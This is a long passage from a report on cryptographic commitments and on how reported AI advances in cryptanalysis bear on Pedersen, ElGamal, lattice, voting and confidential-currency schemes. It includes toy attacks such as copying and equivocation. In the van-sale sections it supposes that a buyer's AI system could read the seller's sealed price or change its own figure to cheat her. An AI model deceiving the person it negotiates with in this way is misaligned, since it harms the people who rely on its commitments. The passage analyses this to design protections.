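The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of cryptographers, saw the results before publication. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, the panel estimated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels in the standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The panel found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, or in attacks by quantum computers on lattices without special structure.

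The existing attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA are much faster than this one at real sizes, so the paper doesn't lower estimates of their current security. It matters as evidence about their future security. The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient but leaves open whether they could ever make it practical. Anthropic is somewhat less confident in these standards over the long run, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. The proofs also still need human checking. A program has verified them against formal statements of the results, but only AI models have compared those statements with the papers.

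The lattice commitment by Baum and colleagues uses polynomials with the kind of structure that the attack exploits. A lattice commitment that uses plain tables of random numbers needs more space, but the attack does not apply to it.

### What the NSA announced and what people infer

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. Its press release, which Valsorda (2026) quotes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, mentioned "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which AI companies had disclosed to the government. In a joint statement that day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber director wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The agencies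 did not say which algorithms were affected, how much security was lost or how much computation an attack would need.

Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The advisory tells operators to look for algorithms outside two approved lists. Its examples include every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, but not RSA, the older system that relies on factoring. Valsorda also reasons that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would threaten little until someone builds a machine for it.

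In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) draws a less confident conclusion from the same list. Earlier NSA guidance already named P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same choices with or without a new attack. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly considers P-256's absence now weak evidence of a break, because the NSA dropped it from its approved suite a decade ago.

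Hurst and Kobeissi have the better argument about the text of the advisory, because the list would look much the same either way. Other evidence supports Valsorda's view. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning that it falls short of its promised security. Google's browser team plans to stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, on 15 March 2027. Such a change is hard to make in three and a half months, and Google was one of five companies that issued a joint statement on the subject. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, attributes the warnings to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic that are separate from the lattice papers.

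So some weakening of 256-bit curves seems more likely than not, but its size is unknown. By 4 December nobody had published an attack. Cook reports a rumor that N-bit curves now offer N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. P-256 would then fall from 128 bits to about 85, and Cook estimates that one attack would cost around $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known of a weakness for over a decade. That is speculation, but security estimates do reflect only the best published attack.

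### What a quantum computer would need

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to compute discrete logarithms with Shor's algorithm have been falling. Quantum Computing Report describes a design for 256-bit elliptic curves that needs 1,098 logical qubits, down from 2,124, while RSA-3072 needs about 2,043. A logical qubit is a reliable unit built from many unreliable physical qubits, often hundreds. In July 2026 a Chinese team reduced the elliptic-curve figure to 835, according to *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026).

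*Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with 20,000 trapped-ion qubits could find one logarithm in 26 days. No such machine exists yet. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* notes that Google has set a 2029 timeline for moving to post-quantum schemes.

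### What each finding would mean for commitments

In the table, the Pedersen and ElGamal schemes use a 256-bit curve, and the rumored attack takes 2⁸⁵ steps.

| Guarantee | Published AI results | The rumored attack on curves | A large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen binding | no practical effect | fails for anyone who can spend about $100 million per h | fails |
| ElGamal hiding | no practical effect | fails at the same price, including for stored commitments | fails, including for stored commitments |
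| Binding of a SHA-256 commitment | no practical effect | no effect | no practical attack known |
| Computational guarantee of a lattice scheme | a quantum attack above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at standard sizes | no effect | no practical attack known |

Nothing in the table affects Pedersen's hiding or ElGamal's binding, because neither relies on a problem being hard.

One calculation breaks the guarantee for everyone who uses the same h, so the number of people sharing h matters more than the total price. No one would spend $100 million to gain 750 euros on Marta's van, but if a million people use the same h, the attack costs $100 per person. An attacker can also finish the calculation years before a victim commits to anything.

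Marta and the buyer can prevent this by deriving a fresh h for each sale from a public hash and a random string that they choose together just beforehand. With Pedersen's scheme, a committer who wanted to cheat would then have only the minutes between the creation of h and the opening. The 26-day quantum calculation and the one-week search in the first table would both take too long. A fresh h helps ElGamal users less. It forces an eavesdropper to do a separate computation for each commitment, but the eavesdropper can keep working for as long as the secret matters.

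### Are large parameters and combined assumptions enough?

The review group advises organizations to use the highest security level their systems support and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Combining schemes is already common for encryption. About 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, typically paired with an older algorithm, and Valsorda notes that the NSA now accepts such pairs after long discouraging them.

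So far, large parameters have held up against AI attacks. In the cost model of HAWK's specification, the cost of attacking the largest version fell from 2²⁸⁸ operations to at most 2¹⁸², and a more aggressive estimate is about 2¹⁴⁷. Even that is about half a million times the 2¹²⁸ steps that would take a gigawatt of mining chips 160 billion years. If the rumor about curves is true, moving from P-256 to P-384 would restore the full 128 bits of security and lengthen each number from 32 bytes to 48. In these cases the attacker's exponent shrank by a fraction, which a longer key can offset.

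Larger parameters do little against an attack whose running time grows slowly with their size. The running time of Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so breaking a 384-bit curve would take a quantum attacker only three or four times as much work as breaking a 256-bit one. Such attacks can also turn up unexpectedly for ordinary computers. SIKE, another candidate in a NIST competition, looked sound for years until researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. None of the published AI results is an attack of this kind, but they span only a few months.

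A commitment that combines two assumptions can stay secure if one of them fails. To protect hiding, Marta splits her price between two perfectly binding schemes, as described earlier, so the buyer must break both to read it. To protect binding, she instead commits to the whole price twice, once with Pedersen's scheme and once, bit by bit, with the statistically hiding hash scheme, and must later open both to the same number. Changing her price then requires both a discrete logarithm and a hash collision. The price stays hidden even from an unbounded buyer, because neither commitment reveals it.

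How much this helps depends on whether the assumptions fail independently. If each has a 5% chance of failing while the secret matters, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. A 1% chance of a discovery that defeats both at once would raise the total to about 1.25%. Such a discovery is harder to dismiss after October, when a result about satisfiability led within days to a new algorithm for elliptic curves. A fast method for satisfiability in general would defeat every computational guarantee in this report, whatever the parameters.

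According to int08h, *The Information* reported on 30 November that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems such as discrete logarithms and lattices, for fear of breaking encryption. If companies keep results on these problems private, users will learn late that their parameters are too small, and the party most likely to know early is one running a strong AI system.

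An unconditional guarantee avoids all these risks, but no scheme can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. Marta's double commitment hides her price forever, but the buyer must still trust that she cannot break both assumptions its binding depends on before she opens it.

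## Which property should be unconditional when one party is far stronger?

Each commitment can have only one unconditional guarantee, so one party has to trust an assumption about what the other cannot compute. When a person deals with a much stronger AI system, a sensible rule is that the unconditional guarantee should protect the weaker party. If the AI commits, the person is the receiver and relies on binding, so binding should be unconditional. If the person commits, she relies on hiding, so hiding should be unconditional.

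### Where the rule comes from

The rule predates current worries about AI. Halevi (1997), in *Theory and Practice of Secret Commitment*, recommends unconditional binding if the committer has considerably more computing power, and unconditional hiding if the receiver does. He argues that this is more efficient because the remaining computational assumption only has to hold against the weaker party, so the scheme can use smaller numbers. Suppose a scheme has to withstand only Marta's laptop for five days, and the laptop does a million group multiplications a second, or about 2³⁹ in total. The generic method of finding a logarithm in a group of 2¹²⁰ members takes about 2⁶⁰ multiplications, more than two million times as many, so a group of that size would be enough.

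Saving a few bytes matters less now than it did in 1997. A better reason for the rule today is that one side can judge the assumption better than the other. Marta cannot find out whether the buyer's system can compute discrete logarithms, and a company that had discovered a fast method might not tell anyone. But the system can estimate fairly well what Marta could do with rented computers before the deal closes, and it can choose the parameters to match. Halevi wrote about computers of unequal power in general, so applying his advice to AI systems extends it.

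The fail-stop signatures that Damgård and colleagues study divide the risk in the same way, protecting the signer unconditionally and the recipients computationally.

The weaker party isn't always the human. If a shopping assistant on a phone bargains with an intelligence agency, the rule protects the assistant.

### Four ways to pair Pedersen and ElGamal

The van sale needs only one commitment if both sides reveal their figures straight away, because the system can answer Marta's commitment in plain text. A second commitment becomes useful when time passes between fixing the figures and revealing them. Suppose Marta and the company fix their figures on Monday and open them on Friday, after a mechanic has examined the van. They agree that the mechanic's report may cancel the sale but must not change the price. Marta commits first, to 8,000 euros, number 3 on the list of eleven prices. The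 system may pay up to 9,500, so the highest listed price it can offer is 9,000, number 4. On Friday the system opens first and Marta second. If both are honest, the van costs 8,500.

Each side can use Pedersen's scheme, which hides perfectly, or ElGamal, which binds perfectly. In the table, the system can compute any discrete logarithm and Marta cannot. The last column shows what she could do with a helper as strong as the system.

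| Marta uses | The system uses | How the system can cheat | How Marta could cheat with a strong helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen | ElGamal | it cannot | read 9,000 on Monday, then open her own commitment to 9,000 |
| Pedersen | Pedersen | choose a new figure on Friday, without knowing hers | open her own commitment to 9,000 once the system has opened |
| ElGamal | ElGamal | read 8,000 on Monday and commit to 8,000 | read 9,000, but too late to change her own figure |
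| ElGamal | Pedersen | read 8,000 on Monday and also choose a new figure on Friday | she could not |

If both sides use Pedersen and the mechanic finds a worn clutch, the system can open its commitment to 8,000 instead of 9,000. This lowers the price to 8,000, although the two sides agreed that the report must not affect it. If both use ElGamal, the system regains the advantage of going second and saves its owner 500 euros. Only the pairing that follows the rule, with Pedersen for Marta and ElGamal for the system, gives the system no way to cheat on the figures. That pairing leaves the company unprotected if Marta turns out to have a strong helper. The opposite pairing would leave Marta with no protection against the system.

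A bargaining strategy that works with sealed envelopes may fail with digital commitments. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. Halpern and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an envelope game carries over to the digital version, but their theorem covers only players with limited computing power.

### Running the mixed protocol

Someone has to make h. In the schemes that Damgård and Nielsen describe, the receiver makes the public key if hiding is unconditional, and the committer makes it if binding is unconditional. The system is the receiver of Marta's Pedersen commitment and the committer of its own ElGamal commitment, so it makes the key in both cases, and one h can serve for both. In the small group used before, the exchange goes like this:

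1. The system sends g = 4 and h = 9. It may know that 9 is 4⁸.
2. Marta checks that neither number is 1 and that both give 1 when raised to the power 11.
3. Marta commits to number 3 with the random number 5 and sends 6.
4. The system commits to number 4 with the random number 3 and sends the pair (18, 2).
5. On Friday the system opens with (4, 3). Marta checks that 4³ leaves 18 and that 4⁴ × 9³ leaves 2.
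6. Marta opens with (3, 5), and the system checks that 4³ × 9⁵ leaves 6.

Before it commits, the system has received only one message that could depend on Marta's price, the number 6. Whatever her price is, each of the eleven possible commitments has probability 1/11. Let P(k | c) be the chance that the system commits to price k after seeing the commitment c, using any method and any amount of computing. If Marta's price is m, the chance that it commits to k is

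P(k | m) = Σ P(k | c) / 11

where the sum runs over the eleven possible values of c. The right-hand side does not contain m, so the system's figure is independent of hers. The figure is also final, because the pair (18, 2) fits only one value.

The system might try to match Marta's price by using her 6 as the second number of its own pair. It would then need a first number, and each of the eleven choices commits it to a different price. The right choice depends on Marta's price, which the system has no information about.

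The order of the openings also protects Marta. The system must decide whether to open before it sees her price, so that decision is also independent of the price. If she opened first, the system could see her 8,000, refuse to open its own 9,000, and offer 8,000 in a new round of talks.

The company relies on Marta being unable to compute the logarithm of 9 by Friday. The system's messages don't help her, since after the opening she could have produced the same pair herself from the figure 4 and the random number 3. With a fresh h for each sale and a signed record of her opening, she has only from Monday to Friday to find the logarithm.

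Marta's protection depends on her random number being truly random. Phones usually compute such numbers from a short random seed, often 128 or 256 bits long. If the seed has 128 bits and the group has 2²⁵⁶ members, only a tiny fraction of the possible random numbers can occur. An unbounded system could try every seed and would almost certainly find only one that fits her commitment and a price on the list. The hiding would then be only computational, even though the formula is the same. Marta can avoid this by rolling a die 150 times, reading the results as a number in base 6 and taking its remainder modulo q. This leaves a bias of less than 2⁻¹³⁰.

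### Copying a commitment without reading it

The protocol fails if the system both commits and opens first. The second number of its pair, 2, is by itself a Pedersen commitment to the system's price under the same h. Marta doesn't know what it contains, but she can multiply it by 9⁴, which is 6 modulo 23, and send the result, 12, as her own commitment. This adds 4 to the random number and leaves the price unchanged.

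On Friday the system opens with (4, 3). After seeing this, Marta opens her 12 with (4, 7), which passes because 4⁴ × 9⁷ = 3 × 4 = 12. Both figures are 9,000, so the van costs 9,000 instead of 8,500. She can do this in every sale and get the most the system will offer. The system can't detect the copy beforehand, since 12 is as likely as any other commitment.

Marta can also shift the price she copies. Suppose she and the system are bidding against each other in an auction where the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. The system commits to 8,000 euros, number 3, with the random number 5, and sends (12, 6). She multiplies the 6 by 4 and gets 24, which is 1 modulo 23, so she sends (12, 1), a commitment to number 4 with the same random number. After the system opens with (3, 5), she opens with (4, 5) and wins by a single step. *Mutually Independent Commitment*, by Liskov, Lysyanskaya and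 colleagues, uses the same example, with a bidder who commits to one cent more than a rival and so wins at the lowest possible price.

Marta does not break hiding or binding in either case. She never learns the system's figure before it opens, and she opens her own commitment to only one value. The rule about computing power doesn't prevent the attack, because the weaker party can carry it out with a single multiplication.

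Having whoever commits first open last does prevent it, because a copier must then open before she has seen the random number she needs. The mixed protocol follows this order, with Marta committing first and opening last. Liskov and colleagues consider the order alone inadequate for protocols in general, because the two values may still be related when the commit phase ends, and some protocols use commitments that nobody opens. In the mixed protocol the values are unrelated, because Marta commits before she sees the system's pair, and the system's figure is independent of hers from the moment it commits.

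Liskov and colleagues also offer a protocol that guarantees independence by the end of the commit phase:

1. Bob commits to a random string.
2. Alice sends a commitment to her value and a second random string.
3. Bob reveals his string, combines the two strings into a public encryption key, and sends his value encrypted under it.

Neither Alice nor Bob controls the key, and if Bob could still relate his value to Alice's, his method could be used to break the hiding of her commitment. But an unbounded party can read both values, so this protocol would not protect Marta.

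The general remedy is a non-malleable commitment, which Dolev, Dwork and Naor introduced in 1991. Seeing someone else's non-malleable commitment gives no noticeable help in committing to a related value. Simpler measures may be enough in some cases. If the system uses a second, separately made h for its own commitment, Marta can no longer open the copied 2, because she would have to express it as a product of powers of 4 and 9. With a hash commitment, each committer can include their own name in the input. If the hash behaves like a random function, nobody can then turn one person's commitment into another's.

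### Strong helpers and public commitments

Marta can rent an AI system too. This matters little for a gain of 500 euros, but the seller of a two-billion-euro company could afford an attack that costs $100 million, the price of the rumored attack on 256-bit curves. Which party is weaker therefore depends on the computing power and methods each could obtain before the deadline. If both can obtain about the same, neither is weaker and the rule does not settle the choice. The company can reduce its risk in the mixed protocol by choosing a larger group. A system that has a method for attacking a 256-bit curve can use a 521-bit one instead, which adds 33 bytes to each number.

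A helper also creates a risk that no commitment scheme covers, because it may need to know Marta's price to advise her and could then reveal it. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, retell a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to learn how much a publisher would pay for his work. He gave his lawyer a sealed minimum price, and the publisher was to make an offer without knowing it. But the lawyer told the publisher the figure, so the publisher could offer exactly that. Marta has reason to worry about the same thing if the buyer's system and her helper run on the same company's servers.

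A published commitment has to hide its value from the strongest party anywhere, because anyone can see it. Suppose the system posts its ElGamal pair on a public website on Monday so that it can't later deny having sent it. The rule takes account only of Marta, who can't compute the logarithm needed to find the committed value. But a rival buyer's system might compute it, find the 9,000, and have its owner offer her 9,100 on Tuesday.

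Readers of this kind can also harm the weaker party. Suppose a hospital's AI system writes an assessment of Marta's health and commits to it, so that nobody can alter it before a court case. Marta needs binding because the system wrote the assessment, and hiding because it is about her. Both properties protect her, so the rule doesn't determine which should be unconditional.

In such a case the hospital can give different strings to different readers. It signs a perfectly binding commitment, hands it to Marta in person, and publishes only a statistically hiding commitment to that signed string. The public string shows when the hospital made the commitment and reveals nothing about her health. If the hospital later opened the public string to something else, Marta could produce the signed one. She must keep the signed string away from computationally powerful readers, and sending it over the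 internet would be risky because an eavesdropper could record the encrypted connection and break it later.

### How long each guarantee has to last

A second argument concerns time instead of strength, because an assumption behind hiding usually has to hold for longer than one behind binding. In *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) distinguish cheating that must succeed while a protocol is running from cheating that can happen later, using a record of the messages. In their example, an algorithm that factors a large number in two weeks would ruin a protocol whose hiding depends on factoring, but would have no immediate effect on one whose binding depends on it.

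One of their protocols uses this difference. The receiver knows a trapdoor that would let the committer cheat, and he gives it to her at the end. By then she can no longer use it to cheat, but it proves that he set up the parameters honestly and so learned none of her secrets.

The two kinds of cheating also carry different risks. A reader who has stored a commitment can keep trying to read it for years, and nobody notices if he fails. A committer who has not yet broken the assumption has to commit first and hope to find a second opening in time. If she doesn't find one, she must either open honestly or refuse to open.

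Halevi's example is a competition in which many people submit secret documents and only the winner has to reveal theirs. Unconditional hiding suits this case because the organizers announce the winner soon, which gives entrants little time to attack binding, but the losers want their documents to stay secret forever.

The argument matters little if both sides open their commitments on Friday, since Marta's price then has to stay secret and fixed for the same few days. It matters if the mechanic's report cancels the sale before Friday, because Marta's price then stays hidden permanently, while the company's 9,000 does not.

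A commitment may also stay unopened for decades. Suppose a company commits in 2026 to the price at which it will buy Marta's land in 2056, and wants to keep the price secret until then. With a Pedersen commitment, the company's AI systems have thirty years to find the logarithm of h, which would let the company open the commitment to a different price. Binding therefore has to last the full thirty years, as hiding does.

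Binding has the advantage here that a committer can renew it. Brassard and colleagues show how a committer can prove that two commitments contain the same bit without revealing the bit. For two Pedersen commitments under the same h, the proof is a single number. If Marta has committed to 3 with the random number 5, giving 6, and again with the random number 8, giving 4, she reveals the difference, 3. Anyone can check that 6 × 9³ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23. Moving to a larger group or a different assumption requires a longer proof. Every five years the company could make a new commitment under stronger parameters and prove that it matches the old one. It must do so while the old assumption still holds, since a company that could already equivocate could also produce a false match.

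Nobody can renew hiding in this way. But renewing binding requires the committer to cooperate, and a company that regrets its promise has good reason to refuse. Marta's contract would therefore have to treat a missed renewal as a breach. She would do better to insist on a perfectly binding commitment, which needs no renewals, even though the company's price might leak.

### Why one choice for everyone fails in the van sale

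Using one kind of commitment everywhere would be simpler, because nobody would have to decide which party is stronger, and there are good arguments for each kind. One argument for unconditional hiding is that a later discovery could expose the values in stored ElGamal commitments but not those in stored Pedersen commitments. Perfectly hiding schemes also allow short commitments to large files, which perfectly binding schemes do not.

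This position holds only if the discovery lies in the future. If the buyer's system can already compute discrete logarithms, its Pedersen commitment does not bind it even at the time of sending, and Marta has no way of knowing.

The case for unconditional binding is that people act on commitments. A receiver may ship goods, turn down other offers or accept an election result. A binding failure makes the promise worthless, while a hiding failure exposes the committer's secret but leaves the promise intact. ElGamal's binding also doesn't depend on how anyone generated h, which rules out the kind of trapdoor found in the Swiss voting system. Halevi suggests that designers may choose the scheme that protects the receiver unconditionally if broken secrecy would cause the committer only slight discomfort and broken binding would seriously harm the receiver.

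But losing a secret can be more than a slight discomfort. Marta uses a commitment to keep the system from seeing her price before it names its own, so a commitment that the system can read has already failed.

Brassard and colleagues considered a similar question for two parties in general, asking which of them it is better to trust, and answered, "We do not know, but it sure is nice to have the choice!" When one party is known to be much stronger, the only safe choice is to let the two use different schemes, with unconditional binding for the stronger party's commitments and unconditional hiding for the weaker party's. As the table of pairings shows, if both use unconditional hiding, the stronger party can change its figure before opening its commitment, and if both use unconditional binding, it can read the weaker party's figure from the commitment.

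Combining commitment schemes is harder when the same public string has to serve many people, some computationally strong and some weak. Designers of voting systems and private money face this problem and have to choose one guarantee for everybody.

### What a commitment leaves the parties free to do

Either side can still refuse to open, as Alice could by hanging up in Blum's coin toss. Liskov and colleagues suggest treating an invalid string, which nobody can open, like a refusal, because sending one has the same effect.

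In the mixed protocol, Marta has the last chance to refuse. On Friday she learns that the company would pay 9,000 euros. She gets 8,500 if she opens her commitment, but if she refuses, she can start new talks and ask for 9,000, so refusing may gain her 500. In the worst case, with a seller at 5,000 and a buyer at 15,000, refusing could gain the seller 5,000. A deposit of 5,000 euros would remove the incentive in every case, but it is more than half the price of the van, and Marta would forfeit it if she lost her random number. The contract could instead let the company buy at the lowest price on the list if she doesn't open. The system needs a similar penalty, because it can also refuse on Friday if prices have fallen since Monday.

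A commitment also doesn't guarantee what happens after the opening. The system can open its 9,000 correctly and the company can still fail to pay. A company could commit to the sentence "We will delete your data after the sale", open it a year later, and have deleted nothing, because the opening proves only that the company chose the sentence a year earlier.

Canetti and colleagues come closer to binding conduct. In their protocols, a seller commits to an entire rule for setting a price or running an auction while keeping it secret. The seller then uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, to convince buyers that the rule has certain properties and that each outcome follows from it. Such a rule could cover a series of decisions by an AI system. The proofs expose a breach but do not prevent it, and they cover only the outcomes that the seller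 announces, so they would not detect a company reselling Marta's data outside the protocol.

Both of their guarantees are also computational, since they depend on the assumption that neither side has "exceedingly high computational power". A sufficiently strong seller could announce an outcome that breaks the rule and still pass the check, and a sufficiently strong buyer could learn the rule. If an AI system runs the mechanism for people, a version with unconditional binding would suit those people better.

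Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain outside their creator's control, can bind conduct directly if it consists of moving money or other assets that the program holds. A smart contract could hold the deposits from the van sale and pay them out according to the openings. But being able to bind oneself to a course of action changes the game. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives the example of a player who may hand over a coin, after which the other player may set off a nuclear war. Without binding commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because carrying out the threat would destroy both players. If the second player can first deploy a program that attacks unless the coin arrives, the first player hands over the coin.

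The same problem affects ordinary sales. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published designs for holding a payment until the buyer has received the goods. In one, a seller can deploy a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive, and the buyer loses the deposit. The other design resists such programs. They also find that deploying a program first is generally an advantage, and an AI system can usually write and deploy one faster than a person can.

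## What did the designers of voting systems and private money choose?

In electronic voting and private money, everyone relies on one public record. The main argument in both has been for unconditional hiding, which makes the correctness of the count or the money supply depend on a computational assumption. Several private currencies made this choice. Most online voting systems in use instead publish encrypted votes, which nobody can alter but which a later discovery could expose.

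### Why published votes may not stay secret

An online election has to convince the losing side that the result is correct. Voting protocols therefore use a public bulletin board, where anyone can find their own ballot and recheck the count, but the ballots must not reveal the votes. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, attributes much of the apparent conflict between these aims to overly strong definitions and argues that a system can offer both.

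Voting systems usually encrypt the votes. Officials called talliers each hold a share of one decryption key. They publish the matching public key, and every voter posts a vote encrypted under it. Haines, Mosaheb and colleagues (2023) report in *SoK*, a survey of 25 voting protocols, that essentially all verifiable systems in practical use work this way, including Helios and Belenios.

Such a ballot, when encrypted with ElGamal, has the same form as Marta's ElGamal commitment, so anyone who finds the logarithm of the election's public key can read every vote. If the rumored attack on 256-bit curves exists, reading ten million ballots would cost about $10 each.

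The survey gives the example of a democracy that falls to an oppressive regime, which then looks up who supported its opponents. Even votes for a university president can still be sensitive years later. Voters who expect their votes to be exposed someday may also vote differently now, which can distort the result.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which elects its officers with Helios, responded by listing aliases instead of names on its bulletin board. *Election Verifiability or Ballot Privacy* (Cuvelier, Pereira and Peters, 2013) points out that the server can still link each alias to a voter, the aliases are sent in unencrypted emails, and voters can no longer check whether the organizers have added ballots of their own. Scantegrity II, a system that uses confirmation codes, has a related weakness. After a few dozen voters, the published codes fit only one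 random seed, and an attacker who finds that seed can work out the vote behind every receipt.

These systems lack everlasting privacy, the property that even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot learn how anyone voted in a past election.

### Hiding the votes and assuming the count

Cramer, Franklin, Schoenmakers and Yung described a way to achieve it in 1996, using Pedersen commitments. Take a yes-or-no vote among three people, with yes as 1 and no as 0, in the small group used before, where g is 4 and h is 9:

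| Voter | Vote | Random number | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Ines | 1 | 8 | 6 |

Marta splits her vote, 1, into two random shares that add up to it modulo 11, here 7 and 5, and splits her random number, 5, into 2 and 3. She posts a commitment to each share. The commitments are 4 and 8, and their product modulo 23 is the 9 in the table. One tallier privately receives 7 and 2, and the other receives 5 and 3. A single share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, so neither tallier alone learns anything about her vote, even with unlimited computing power.

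Each voter also posts a zero-knowledge proof that the commitment contains a 0 or a 1. Without this proof, a voter could commit to 5 and cast five votes.

When the polls close, each tallier adds up the shares and random numbers it holds and publishes only the sums. These sums combine to give 2 yes votes and the total of the random numbers, 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Anyone can multiply the three public commitments, which gives 13 modulo 23, and check that 4² × 9⁵ is also 13 modulo 23.

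The guarantee that the count is correct depends on the discrete logarithm being hard to compute. A tallier who knew that 9 is 4⁸ could alter its own sums to announce zero yes votes with the random number 8, because 9⁸ is also 13. Every ballot would still be on the board, so voters could not detect the change by looking for their own.

Cuvelier and colleagues accept the risk of forged proofs because a forgery that appears twenty years after the election will not convince anyone, whereas a vote exposed that late can still hurt the voter.

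In the 1996 design, a dishonest tallier could get Marta's ballot discarded, without computing any logarithms, by claiming that her private numbers didn't match her public commitments. In 2019 Ge and colleagues fixed this by having each tallier who receives valid numbers sign a receipt, which the voter posts with the ballot.

This kind of privacy also requires the voter to do work for each tallier. To reduce that work, Cramer, Gennaro and Schoenmakers proposed a scheme whose public record is only computationally private. Haines and colleagues consider the reduction negligible, because real elections rarely have more than a handful of talliers.

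In 2006, Tal Moran and Moni Naor designed a polling-station protocol with everlasting privacy. A tallier shuffles the perfectly hiding commitments, opens them in the new order, and proves in zero knowledge that the opened votes are the ones that went in. That tallier learns how everyone voted, so in 2007 they divided the job between two talliers. Each gives the voter a secret random number, called a mask, and she publishes her vote minus both masks. If she votes for option 3 of eleven and the masks are 9 and 6, she publishes 10 modulo 11, which could result from any vote. The design requires exactly two talliers and a polling station.

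### Two bulletin boards

Cuvelier and colleagues wanted voters to send one message, whatever the number of talliers, and still leave a perfectly hiding public record. Their voter sends an encrypted ballot that contains a perfectly hiding commitment to the vote, together with an encryption of what the talliers need to open it. The talliers keep two boards:

1. They store the whole encrypted ballot on a secret board that only they can read.
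2. They copy the commitment alone to the public board, next to the voter's name.
3. After the polls close, they multiply all the encrypted ballots into one and decrypt only that, which gives the total and its opening.
4. They publish the total and the opening on the public board.

An auditor checks the proof that each commitment contains a valid vote, multiplies the commitments, and checks the opening of the total. The commitments and the total already determine this opening, so it gives an unbounded reader no new information. For complicated ballots, such as rankings, the talliers shuffle the entries on both boards in the same way and open them one by one.

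The public board reveals nothing about individual votes, so it can list voters' names, and an observer can ask them whether they voted. The extra computation was modest even in 2013, when Cuvelier and colleagues estimated that a web browser would need less than a second to prepare a ballot.

The designers of voting systems also had a practical reason to choose perfect hiding. Election offices already run elections that nobody can verify, and they are more likely to add an audit trail if it doesn't reduce voters' privacy.

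If the secret board leaks, anyone who can break the encryption can read the votes, just as in Helios. Separating the boards also makes some disputes harder to settle. The talliers may reject a ballot by claiming its validity proof is wrong, but the public board does not contain that proof. To find out who is lying, a judge would need to see information that is only computationally private.

### What voting systems did with the idea

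Ten years later, Haines and colleagues judged four of the 25 protocols they assessed to be promising. They preferred the 1996 scheme with its gap closed and the two-board design. In both, the public board shows who voted without revealing their votes. Neither existed as a complete system that an election office could use.

Belenios, another of the four, had already been used in many real elections. It protects past votes by concealing who cast each one. An official gives every voter a pseudonym, and everlasting privacy depends on that official never revealing which pseudonym belongs to which voter. If the encryption is broken, the votes are as readable as those in Helios. According to the survey, the pseudonyms also make several attacks on the correctness of the count possible if an official or the bulletin board is dishonest.

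Long-term privacy is still in demand. Moser, Mueller and colleagues (2024) write in a study of verifiable online voting that many elections need it.

Even the preferred designs do not guarantee everlasting privacy against every attacker. Marta has to send her shares or her encrypted ballot to the talliers, and over the internet she relies on public-key encryption, which cannot be unconditionally secure. Someone who recorded her connection could read it if that encryption were later broken. Protocol designers therefore use the term "practical everlasting privacy" for privacy against attackers who have everything on the public board but did not record the network traffic.

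Haines and colleagues still consider this safer than concealing who sent each ballot. Agencies that monitor the internet cannot store everything, so they mainly keep metadata, which records who contacted whom and when. Metadata can be enough to link a voter to an anonymous ballot, but it does not contain the vote.

### Hidden amounts and unseen counterfeiting

A private currency, much like an election, must let everyone check that the sums are right without seeing the numbers. On the Bitcoin ledger every amount is public. In 2013 Adam Back proposed hiding the amounts, and Beam's *Confidential Transactions* credits Gregory Maxwell and Pieter Wuille with developing the idea. Blockstream's *Pedersen commitments* describes its use in the Liquid Network, where the commitments to a payment's input amounts must balance the commitments to its output amounts plus a fee.

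Suppose Marta owns a coin worth 7 units, which the ledger records as 12, a commitment to 7. She pays a mechanic 4 units and, assuming no fees, keeps 3. The ledger then records the two commitments from the earlier example, 2 for the payment and 6 for her change. Everyone checks that 2 × 6 = 12.

That check alone would also let her turn the 7 units into two coins of 9 units each, because 18 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. Each new coin therefore carries a range proof, which shows that its hidden amount is below a limit small enough that the sums never wrap around.

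Someone who knows that h is g⁸ can evade both checks. The commitment to Marta's change, 6, opens to 3 units with the random number 5 and also to 7 units with the random number 10. If she spends it as 7, she creates four extra units. Because the amounts are hidden, nobody can add up the coins and notice. Ruffing and Malavolta (2017) warn in *Switch Commitments* that such an attacker could endanger the entire currency by creating money from nothing.

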